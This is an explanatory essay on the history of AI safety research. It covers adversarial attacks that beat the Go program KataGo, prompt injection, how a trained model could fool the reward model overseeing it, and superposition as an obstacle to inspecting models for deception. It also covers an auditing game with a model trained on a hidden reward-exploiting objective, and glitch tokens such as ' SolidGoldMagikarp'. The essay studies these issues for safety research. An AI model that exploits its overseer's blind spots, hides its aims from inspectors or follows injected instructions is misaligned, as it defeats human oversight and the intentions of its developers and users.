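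More search helped KataGo only a little. With 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to beat the best human players, it lost 95.7% of games. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was winning by exploiting a specific blind spot, not by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

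KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and tried others. Each defence worked against the attack it was designed for and failed against a newly trained one:

| Defence | Old attack's wins | New attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No early passing (2022) | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 search steps |
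| 0.08% of training games start from ring positions (from December 2022) | 0 of 50 games at 32 steps | 47% at 4,096 steps |
| More such training, with newer attacks added (to May 2024) | none | 56% at 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | under 5% at 256 steps | 81% at 512 steps |

The last of these new attacks needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and human players can easily defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspected that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

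These results undermine the hope that superhuman ability brings robustness. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because KataGo had the right objective, winning, but misjudged the position. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

### When the exploited network is the overseer

In March 2023, FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of the Go research, connected its results to alignment in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay observes that the safety community had often assumed that robustness would improve naturally as systems became more capable. It argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system depend on helper systems to train or check it, such as a reward model, which stands in for human judgement during training. The plan fails if the main system can fool its helper, which it may learn to do because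 training rewards it for outputs the helper rates highly.

This is the same problem as the cleaning robot's, but with evidence that even very capable networks have blind spots. The essay rates the risk as high for methods that train the main system on a helper's approval and lower for methods that only imitate people, though it calls these ratings subjective. The training process might be too crude to find a helper's weak points, but a more capable main system with some knowledge of the helper could find them more easily. The essay treats an aligned main system that outsiders could fool as less of a concern, since it might be able to repair itself. It favours alignment methods that work even when the helpers have faults, because a great deal of research on making networks robust had made only modest progress.

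### Why language models made it news again

Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in August 2019 that an automated search could find short pieces of text that made language systems, including OpenAI's GPT-2, go wrong. When researchers described a similar search on an alignment forum in early 2023, a reader pointed them to the 2019 paper, and someone replied that they had not been aware of it. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison popularized the name "prompt injection" for attacks that slip instructions into the text a language model processes. He modelled the name on SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases, so the problem entered public discussion as a security flaw. In June 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put both vocabularies into the title of a paper, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

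Redwood's injury filter came 33 months after Wallace's paper, and Carlini's paper came 46 months after it, nearly a decade after the discovery in image models. Several things probably contributed to this second delay. The research on images mostly concerned changes too small to see, and text has no direct equivalent because a changed word is visible. Early language models such as GPT-2 also weren't trained to refuse requests, so an odd output didn't clearly count as a failure. Failures became easier to identify once developers trained assistants to refuse certain requests.

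The older research also looked academic. Carlini gave a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, about ten years after the discovery of adversarial examples. He recalled an altered photograph of a cat that a network labelled as guacamole, and said it was not a real threat. The example mattered because it pointed to a fundamental weakness in how networks behave. He introduced himself as a computer security person speaking to an unfamiliar audience and told the history from the beginning as a warning.

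### Alignment problem or ordinary security?

Some researchers draw no firm line between security problems and alignment problems. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Christiano argued that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One of his reasons was that any serious failure that could arise naturally in an advanced AI would probably first appear because someone had engineered it. In the discussion afterward, a critic described an AI system that fails only when it sees a certain password, which the system knows but outsiders would have trouble guessing. The RSA-2048 example has the same structure, and both suggest that searching for attacks could miss the most worrying alignment failures.

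Christiano also said he would be satisfied with protection against attackers no more intelligent than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A commenter doubted that this made the task easier, arguing that finding and fixing weak points can't protect a system from an attacker even slightly more intelligent than its defenders. When Christiano suggested adversarial training, the commenter answered that such an AI could still find kinds of weakness the defenders had missed.

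Carlini offered a different reason for alignment researchers to study attacks. An attacker deliberately searches for the worst case, so if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, the model is very unlikely to misbehave by chance. But he also advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples, because his own field had failed to solve that problem.

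Researchers also disagree about which fields belong within others. Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, used "safety" as the broad term and "alignment" for the narrower task of building systems whose aims match human preferences. The survey *AI safety* (2020) counted adversarial robustness as a branch of safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) reports that Amodei and colleagues treated security as a neighbouring field, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues placed it within safety, and some security researchers placed safety within security.

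Asking who finds the bad input and whose aims the system then serves helps separate security problems from alignment problems. If a user persuades a chatbot to help with something its developer forbids, the chatbot is doing what the user wants, and it is enough to treat this as a security problem. If training rewards a model for fooling its overseer, the problem is one of alignment, because keeping outsiders away won't help. Prompt injection falls between the two. An assistant that follows instructions hidden in a document is pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended, but an attacker chose that aim.

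### Official texts and the state of the defences

Official bodies adopted the security framing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology circulated a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in October 2019, almost six years after Szegedy's paper. It published a final version covering generative AI in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The European Commission included adversarial examples in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and they remain in Article 15 of the Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The article requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults, as in the reliability framing, and also attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. It does not address an AI system that exploits its own overseer.

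Defences have improved much less than the amount of research would suggest. Carlini estimated in his talk that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on the subject. He showed that the best result on a standard set of small images had levelled off after 2020. He also showed how unreliable published claims could be. A defence from a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary images and seemed to do even better under its designers' own attack. When Carlini changed one character in their attack code, accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

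A test can fail to find an adversarial example because the network is robust or because the attack is poor. A mathematical proof would settle the question, but proofs are feasible only in simple cases. In an October 2025 keynote on twenty years of the field, Biggio reported that when researchers repaired faulty attacks on four published defences, one defence's accuracy under attack fell from 94% to 0%. He said progress was still small after more than twenty years, but he was more hopeful about tasks with simple inputs and tightly constrained attackers. For example, a filter for malicious database queries withstood more than 90% of adversarial attacks after robust training, up from 40%.

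Language models may be harder to defend, or at least harder to test. An image has a correct label, so anyone can count errors, but Biggio pointed out that nobody has clearly defined what a secure language model must do. Carlini said he could judge a new defence for image classifiers in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

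## How did neurons with several meanings become a safety concern?

One neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google and also known as InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It matters for safety because some alignment researchers hope to check AI systems by looking inside them, and a neuron with several unrelated meanings is hard to check. The neuron itself has harmed nobody and would be of no obvious use to an attacker. Researchers reported such neurons in 2016, named them in 2020 and published a safety argument about them in September 2022.

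### The cat-and-car neuron

Chris Olah and colleagues showed the neuron, unit 55 in a layer called mixed4e, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly either run many images through the network and collect those that produce the strongest response, or start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the response. The second method yields an artificial picture of what excites the neuron. A single picture may show only one of several causes, so Olah's team generated several at once and optimized them to differ from one another as well. For unit 55, this produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars.

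A neuron can respond to different-looking things and still have one meaning. A neuron for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Researchers call such a neuron multifaceted and use "polysemantic" only for a neuron that responds to unrelated things. The team returned to the cat-and-car neuron a little over two years later and ruled out a hidden common factor, such as a curve found in both cats and cars. The neuron responded to cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

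### Who saw it first?

The idea that a neuron can have several meanings came before researchers observed such neurons. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued for distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things. On this view, one should not expect a neuron to have a single meaning. But this was a theory of how networks could or should work, and by the early 2010s researchers studying image classifiers routinely looked for the meaning of individual neurons.

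The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples began by challenging the practice of interpreting neurons one at a time. Earlier researchers had taken the images that most excited one neuron and noted what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, meaning random weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. They picked the images with the largest value of φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the list of the layer's outputs for image x and v is a random list of weights. On handwritten digits, one direction favoured a loop at the lower left and another a round stroke at the top. The groups looked as coherent as those for single neurons, and the same was true of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in the whole space of outputs rather than in individual neurons.

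They judged the groups by eye, and later work showed that they had overstated their claim. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether any direction is as meaningful as any other by randomly rotating a network's internal representation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons but keeps all the information. If the claim were true, rotation would have made no difference, but it made the units significantly less interpretable. Olah's team found that random directions often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons did.

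Szegedy's team therefore found a reason to distrust single neurons but did not describe one with unrelated meanings. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who had earlier described fooling images, came closer in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which aimed to produce better pictures of what neurons detect. For each hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and used the blurry result as the starting point for an artificial picture.

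In the layers near the end of the network, many neurons seemed to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts", which the three believed nobody had reported before. One looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so they suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron, which would make it merely multifaceted. Another possibility was that their clusters were impure. The three tried two more techniques, which didn't settle the question, and left it to future research. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which traces the history of the idea, finds a truly polysemantic neuron in the earlier paper's supplementary material.

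February 2016 is thus the best date for the first traceable observation, and November 2017 for an unmistakable example. The name came later, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the term "polysemantic neurons" and proposed superposition as an explanation.

### How superposition works

The explanation came from tracing a car detector through InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron for cars. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture is unlikely to come from a failure to tell them apart.

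Olah's team suggested that mixing meanings in one neuron lets a network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell them apart. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a little confusion between features (properties of the input such as "wheel" or "fur") is acceptable, a network can store many more of them than it has neurons.

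Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this in a network small enough to understand completely. It compresses a list of features and tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature, and most are usually zero. The matrix W compresses these into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands them back to n. The constant b shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training makes the output x′ as close as possible to x, with errors on important features counting more. Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow showing the direction in which the network stores one feature.

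A network with two dimensions for five features stores them differently depending on how often they occur. If they are usually present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

Suppose that all the arrows have length 1, b is zero, and only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Wx is then simply the first arrow. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares it with each of the five arrows and gives the cosine of the angle between them:

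(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The first feature has come back intact. Its two neighbours, at 72°, each show a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the two arrows on the far side, at 144°, show −0.81. ReLU turns the negative values into zero and leaves

(1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31)

The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without ReLU it would be 1.5. A network that stored only two features would make no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, an average of 0.6 if all five were equally common and important. The pentagon therefore has a lower error than dropping three features, but only because ReLU removes the negative overlaps.

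A negative b can also remove the remaining false signals, but it makes partly active features come back too weak. If the arrows were about 20% longer and b were −0.45, a feature at full strength would come back as 1 and its neighbours as zero, but a feature at half strength would come back as 0.28 instead of 0.5. In the experiments, training produced a slightly negative b and slightly longer arrows.

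The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first and third features are both present at full strength, with b back at zero, the output is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), so the strongest signal belongs to the second feature, which is absent. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 2% of cases. At 50%, they would do so in 81% of cases, and the pentagon would be useless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely present.

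The pentagon has directions but no real neurons, because nothing distinguishes the two hidden numbers from any other pair of axes. When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, features lined up with individual neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common, and several when they were rarer. At some levels of rarity, the same network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. Networks could also compute with shared neurons. Computing a number's absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive and one for negative inputs, so 40 neurons have room for 20 features without sharing. Given 100 sparse features, a network with 40 neurons learned to handle more than 40 of them, with some errors.

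Evidence from larger networks is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists several matches, including the rising share of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1 and the extremely polysemantic neurons early in language models, where features should be very sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might occur only in their toy models. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported what its researchers believed was the first example of neurons in superposition in real language models. Several neurons together, rather than a single one, represented a phrase such as "social security". Each also responded to a different set of other phrases, so only the right phrase activated all of them at once.

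### From a research obstacle to a safety argument

Olah had a safety motive before he had a name for these neurons. He co-authored the 2016 paper on the cleaning robot, and on 1 November 2019 Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. Olah commented that Hubinger had given "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

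The first benefit on Olah's list was that developers could use interpretability tools, which reveal what goes on inside a network, to check whether an AI system had learned something dangerous before they released it, and start again if it had. For this to work, the tools had to catch problems reliably. Olah's group at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly changed a network, for instance so that it labelled any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to identify the change without seeing any of the resulting errors. Olah believed that people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

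Neurons with several unrelated meanings are a difficulty for that plan, but the 2019 post doesn't mention them. It attributes muddled concepts to networks being too small to express the right ones, and reports that Olah expected concepts to get crisper as networks improved, at least up to about human level. This did not hold for neurons in language models. Three years later, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, wrote that neurons with one clean meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

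*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, presented polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to its research programme, which was to understand a network by reading the connections between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can consider separately. The article made no argument about safety. Alignment researchers very likely knew of it, since Hubinger recommended it on the Alignment Forum the day it came out.

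Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to safety in September 2022. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. One way would be to list every feature in the model and show that none of them takes part in such behaviour. In a network without superposition, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. Superposition breaks this match, so nobody can know whether they have found every feature. They called superposition "a clear challenge to the most promising path we see" for ruling out harmful behaviour or catching "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for.

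The alignment concern was that a model could hide an unintended aim where its inspectors can't see it. The researchers were careful not to claim that a list of the model's features would prove too much. A model that understands the world will have some representation of deception, just as a person who never lies knows what lying is. Inspectors would have to show that the model does not use that representation in the wrong places, which is harder than showing that it isn't there.

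The lag depends mainly on which sighting counts:

| First observation | Date | Time until September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions look as meaningful as neurons | December 2013 | 8 years 9 months |
| The diver-and-turtle neuron | February 2016 | 6 years 7 months |
| The cat-and-car neuron | November 2017 | 4 years 10 months |

The second row fits the definition of the recognition lag best. Ending the count in November 2019 would shorten the lag to three years and nine months, but Hubinger's post explains why inspection matters without pointing out that polysemantic neurons prevent it. People may well have made the connection in conversation before 2022, which would also shorten the lag. Recognition took another two and a half years after the neurons had a name and a proposed cause, even though much of that work came from people who already cared about safety.

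### Trying to separate the meanings

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, extract the features from ordinary networks afterwards, or combine the two. The first seemed to have drawbacks. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had replaced each neuron's activation function with one that discouraged features from sharing neurons. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), this change increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made the others less interpretable.

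The second approach, sparse dictionary learning, attracted most of the work. It assumes that the list of a layer's outputs, h, is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large "dictionary", and it tries to learn that dictionary. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that computes

f = ReLU(Ah + c) and ĥ = Df + d

Here f is a long list of feature strengths, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and A, c and d are also learned. Training minimizes

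‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero. A larger λ makes the reconstruction worse but leaves fewer active features, which tend to be easier to interpret.

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. These features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Replacing the layer's output with a reconstruction built from the features preserved about 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

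In May 2024 a larger Anthropic team reported millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, some of them related to deception and to dangerous content. The list was incomplete. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary, with room for 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. This is a bad sign for any argument that depends on a complete list, because a feature for deception could be missing too, and nobody would know to look for it.

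Anthropic ran its own version of the auditing game in March 2025. Researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so the result does not show that they needed to extract features.

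The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe of the model's internal activity was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers that used a single feature extracted by an autoencoder did badly. Those that used about 20 features fit their training examples but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the model's activity also did worse, which suggested that the autoencoders were discarding relevant information. The team decided to give such research a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, after comparing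 the methods on 113 datasets.

These tests weakened the case for sparse autoencoders more than they weakened the 2022 argument. A probe has to be trained on labelled examples of the problem it is meant to detect. People can collect examples of harmful requests, but probes are little help with dangers nobody has imagined. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features to help catch such dangers, but nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders can provide one either.

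Some researchers have gone back to building networks that are easier to understand. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers could isolate small, understandable circuits for simple tasks, but the models were less capable than ordinary ones of similar size, and the method became difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Elhage and colleagues had expected this kind of tradeoff, since superposition lets a network behave like a larger one.

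### A possible link to adversarial examples

Superposition may also cause harm more directly, by making a network easier to attack. Each feature's output depends slightly on many others, which would not happen if the network stored each feature separately. An attacker can change all of those other features slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and the small effects add up, as they did in Goodfellow's linear classifier.

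Elhage and colleagues measured this in their toy networks. When an attacker could change the input by a tenth of its average size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80% of the input, which they considered unreasonable. They hesitated to extend the result to real networks because adversarial examples had good explanations that did not involve superposition.

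In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could show only the second effect, using adversarial training. The same year, Edward Stevinson and colleagues showed that the arrangement of features in small synthetic networks predicted which attacks would succeed, and found similar patterns in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. There is good evidence that superposition can make toy networks vulnerable, but how much of the vulnerability of large networks it explains is an open question.

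### Is an obstacle to inspection a safety problem?

A sceptic could say that none of this makes polysemantic neurons dangerous. A network full of them may be harmless, and a network whose neurons each have one clear meaning could still pursue a terrible aim. Polysemanticity makes it harder for researchers to tell harmless networks from dangerous ones, but slow computers and badly written papers also make AI harder to understand, and they aren't considered safety problems.

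Some dangers depend partly on models being hard to inspect, although the objection is right that the neurons do no damage themselves. Hubinger's remedy for deceptive models, for example, relied on an overseer who could look inside them. If superposition prevents that, it removes a safeguard in a way that slow computers do not.

How serious this problem is depends on how much anyone relies on inspecting a model's features. In 2022 nobody was using a complete list of features to decide whether to release a model, so the argument concerned a plan for the future. Failed inspection matters less to a developer who expects to catch bad behaviour through testing, monitoring or probes. The DeepMind results make relying on these methods more attractive for known dangers. The methods are weaker when a model might conceal its aims from testers, so superposition matters more in that case.

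## Were glitch tokens ever a safety problem?

In early 2023, when people asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The word, a Reddit user's name, was one of more than a hundred glitch tokens in the model's vocabulary. Two researchers came across these tokens while looking inside language models for another purpose. The earliest clear arguments that the tokens could harm anyone date from 2024, and they described modest harms.

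### How a username becomes a token

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into fragments, or tokens, from a fixed list called the vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in the list. OpenAI built the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model it released in 2019, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the list as a new token. In a text that contains "low" five times and "new" three times, the first four merges produce "lo", "low", "ne" and "new". OpenAI ran 50,000 merges. Adding the 256 bytes and a marker for the end of a document gives 50,257 tokens.

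This method chooses tokens only by frequency, so even a pointless string can become one. On the Reddit forum r/counting, members count upwards together, one number per comment, and a leaderboard lists the most active. The usernames of several members, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, became tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. So did strings from computer game logs and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which appears in the code of a bridal shop's web pages.

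OpenAI then seems to have trained its models on more carefully chosen text, in which these strings were rare or absent. This matters because a model learns about a token only by meeting it. Each token t has an embedding, a list of numbers eₜ that represents it inside the network (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The numbers start out random. In a model that keeps separate tables for reading and writing tokens, one training step changes the reading table by

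eₜ ← eₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the gradients at the k places where the token occurs in that step's text, and η is the step size. If the token never occurs, the bracket is empty and the embedding keeps its random starting value. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which moves an unused embedding towards zero but gives it no meaning. A user who types the token therefore gives the network an input close to noise.

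The writing table has a different problem. To choose the next token, the model gives each one a score, uₜ · h, where h is the model's internal state and uₜ is the token's entry in the writing table. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so it only ever lowers the score of a token absent from the training data. The model ends up unable to read such a token and very unlikely to write it.

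GPT-2 uses one table both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so training changes the embeddings of unused tokens only in ways that make those tokens less likely as output. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the discovery post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, thought this was the source of the strange results. The commenter was also surprised that OpenAI had kept GPT-2's vocabulary for GPT-3, given "a lot of random jank in there".

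Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the company filtered out the missing text, and filtering may not explain every case. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is on the list, guessed that someone had removed material about him because a model was defaming him, though others disputed this. In September 2024 a forum contributor found a second way for tokens to become rare. The fragment " practition" has a token, but so do " practitioner" and " practitioners", and the tokenizer normally uses the longer ones. In a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, " practition" occurred on its own only 13 times, mostly in misspellings. It is left over from an early merge, like "lo" in the example above, so it would be rare even if no one had deleted any text.

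### A search for typical tokens turns up strange ones

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, both in the alignment research training programme SERI-MATS, were developing a way to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) describes this method, a textual counterpart to the artificial pictures that show what activates a neuron in an image classifier.

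Their method assumed that tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To check this, they clustered the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an openly available model with the same vocabulary. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few tokens kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest.

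Rumbelow and Watkins found that the embeddings of glitch tokens in GPT-J lay near the centre of the whole vocabulary, after first guessing wrongly that they were the shortest embeddings. Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), put " SolidGoldMagikarp" at a distance of 0.063 from that centre, compared with 1.003 for the average token. In the largest GPT-2 model, glitch tokens were instead among the farthest from the centre. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, and that the models had started from different ones.

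Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave baffling answers. They then asked an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, one at a time. A program discarded every token that the model repeated correctly. They gave the few thousand that remained to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 proved problematic. They judged 241 of these "merely confused". ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", for example, probably because the fragment seldom appeared alone in its training data. They called the other 133 "truly weird".

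When prompted with glitch tokens, GPT-3 sometimes claimed not to have heard, repeated a different word or insulted the user. It replied to one request with "You are a banana", and to another by spelling out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Some answers also varied even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always have chosen the most probable next token. They suspected that tiny rounding errors were deciding between tokens with almost equal probabilities. A reader had seen the same variation with ordinary prompts, so it was not unique to glitch tokens.

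GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string rarely worked. Rumbelow and Watkins instead showed them three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string to copy.

| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | Ordinary English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2, largest | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
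| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column shows that the models do not fail on every unfamiliar string. A tokenizer cuts strings of random letters and digits into short pieces that the model knows well, and GPT-J copied all 100 such strings. The models failed when a long string reached them as one unfamiliar token. The researchers already suspected the 85 tokens they tested, so the table shows how badly the models handled such tokens but not how common they are. Rumbelow and Watkins also called their own definition of the category fuzzy, and readers kept finding more examples.

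### Had anyone seen them before?

GPT-2's vocabulary has been public since 2019, so anyone could have seen the strange entry " SolidGoldMagikarp" in it. But identifying it as a neural network anomaly required somebody to notice that models mishandled it.

In a Twitter exchange dated 2 February 2023, three days before the LessWrong post, one user said " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a favourite token and credited the researcher Leo Gao. The exchange does not show when Gao noticed the token or whether he had tried it on a model. Someone also suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it. But a participant who was already experimenting with such tokens later credited Rumbelow and Watkins with the discovery, so word of their results had probably spread before they published.

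A much earlier record comes from Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind the injury filter. In December 2021 a researcher there wrote notes on GPT-2's embeddings, and published them almost unedited in 2022. One experiment removed all the layers between input and output. The remaining model should have returned each token unchanged, and it did for nearly all of them, but for a small group it returned a different token. Many of these exceptions looked like fragments of web code, and their embeddings were close together.

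The researcher guessed that this was a "wastebasket" for tokens that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but not in the training text, which is close to the explanation that others reached in 2023. The notes also record that GPT-3, when given "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" to continue from, produced plausible code for the bridal shop's pages. The odd behaviour showed up most clearly when people asked a model to repeat a token rather than continue from it.

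Other recollections are harder to use. After the LessWrong post, the creator of a Reddit bot called TPPStreamerBot recalled typing an unrelated username into a text-generating website and getting back text that mentioned the bot. The recollection is undated, so it can't be traced. Another reader pointed to a January 2023 Reddit thread about a bizarre ChatGPT mistake, but it is unclear whether a glitch token caused it.

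### Curiosity, warning or fault?

Some readers of the LessWrong post saw nothing to worry about. One suspected that the cause was hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional spaces where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Rumbelow and Watkins found this helpful. Hubness may well explain why the same tokens appeared near so many cluster centres, but it does not explain why GPT-3 responded to them with insults. The insults are not very alarming, though, if the model was continuing a conversation after receiving noise.

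Within days of the discovery, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, said the work showed "at least the outer ring of" a security mindset, because the researchers had looked for ways to break a model instead of imagining how it would work well. He also mentioned that such anomalies might be exploitable, but he was praising the kind of research and didn't claim that these tokens were dangerous. Readers discussed whether to keep such findings private until OpenAI declared a model reliable, so that the company could not quietly fix the faults first.

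Another early response was to use glitch tokens as a tool for alignment research. A researcher known as janus found that a model trained to follow instructions tended to mishandle a token in the same way as the model it was built from. When janus asked text-davinci-002 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model was 99.99% likely to begin the word with "dis" (as in "disperse"). Among five candidate parent models, the true parent gave "dis" a probability of 32%, and the others gave it at most 0.04%. The test did not identify a parent for two other instruction-trained models.

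A collaborator hoped that similar fingerprints could show early in training whether a model was developing a hidden aim, while the model was still too weak to conceal it. Developers could then restart training. One critic replied that the differences between models' fingerprints had come from their random starting weights, which might have nothing to do with their aims. To learn what a deceptive model's fingerprint looked like, developers would also need a model that was known to be deceptive but was still harmless.

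The post became eligible for LessWrong's annual review at the end of 2024, and one reviewer there made a more general argument about alignment. People easily come to think of language models as humanlike, the reviewer argued, but glitch tokens show how alien the models can be when an input lies outside their training data, and many worries about AI goals concern such inputs. The reviewer granted that the mechanism was no longer mysterious, but attributed this partly to hindsight and asked what else might look bizarre beforehand and obvious afterwards. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about unfamiliar situations, but it is weak evidence that models have hidden goals, because a model that misreads a username isn't pursuing one.

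Claims of direct harm came in the spring of 2024. In April, Yuxi Li and colleagues published a classification of glitch tokens and their symptoms. When they asked text-davinci-003 what it knew about "TheNitrome", it began to explain that curry is a type of dish. When they wrote the name as "The Nitrome", it correctly described a company that makes computer games. They also reported an obscene insult in reply to a string of question marks and hyphens, and argued that glitch tokens should be found so that such replies would not harm users. Rumbelow and Watkins had published the same insult fourteen months earlier as an example of strange behaviour.

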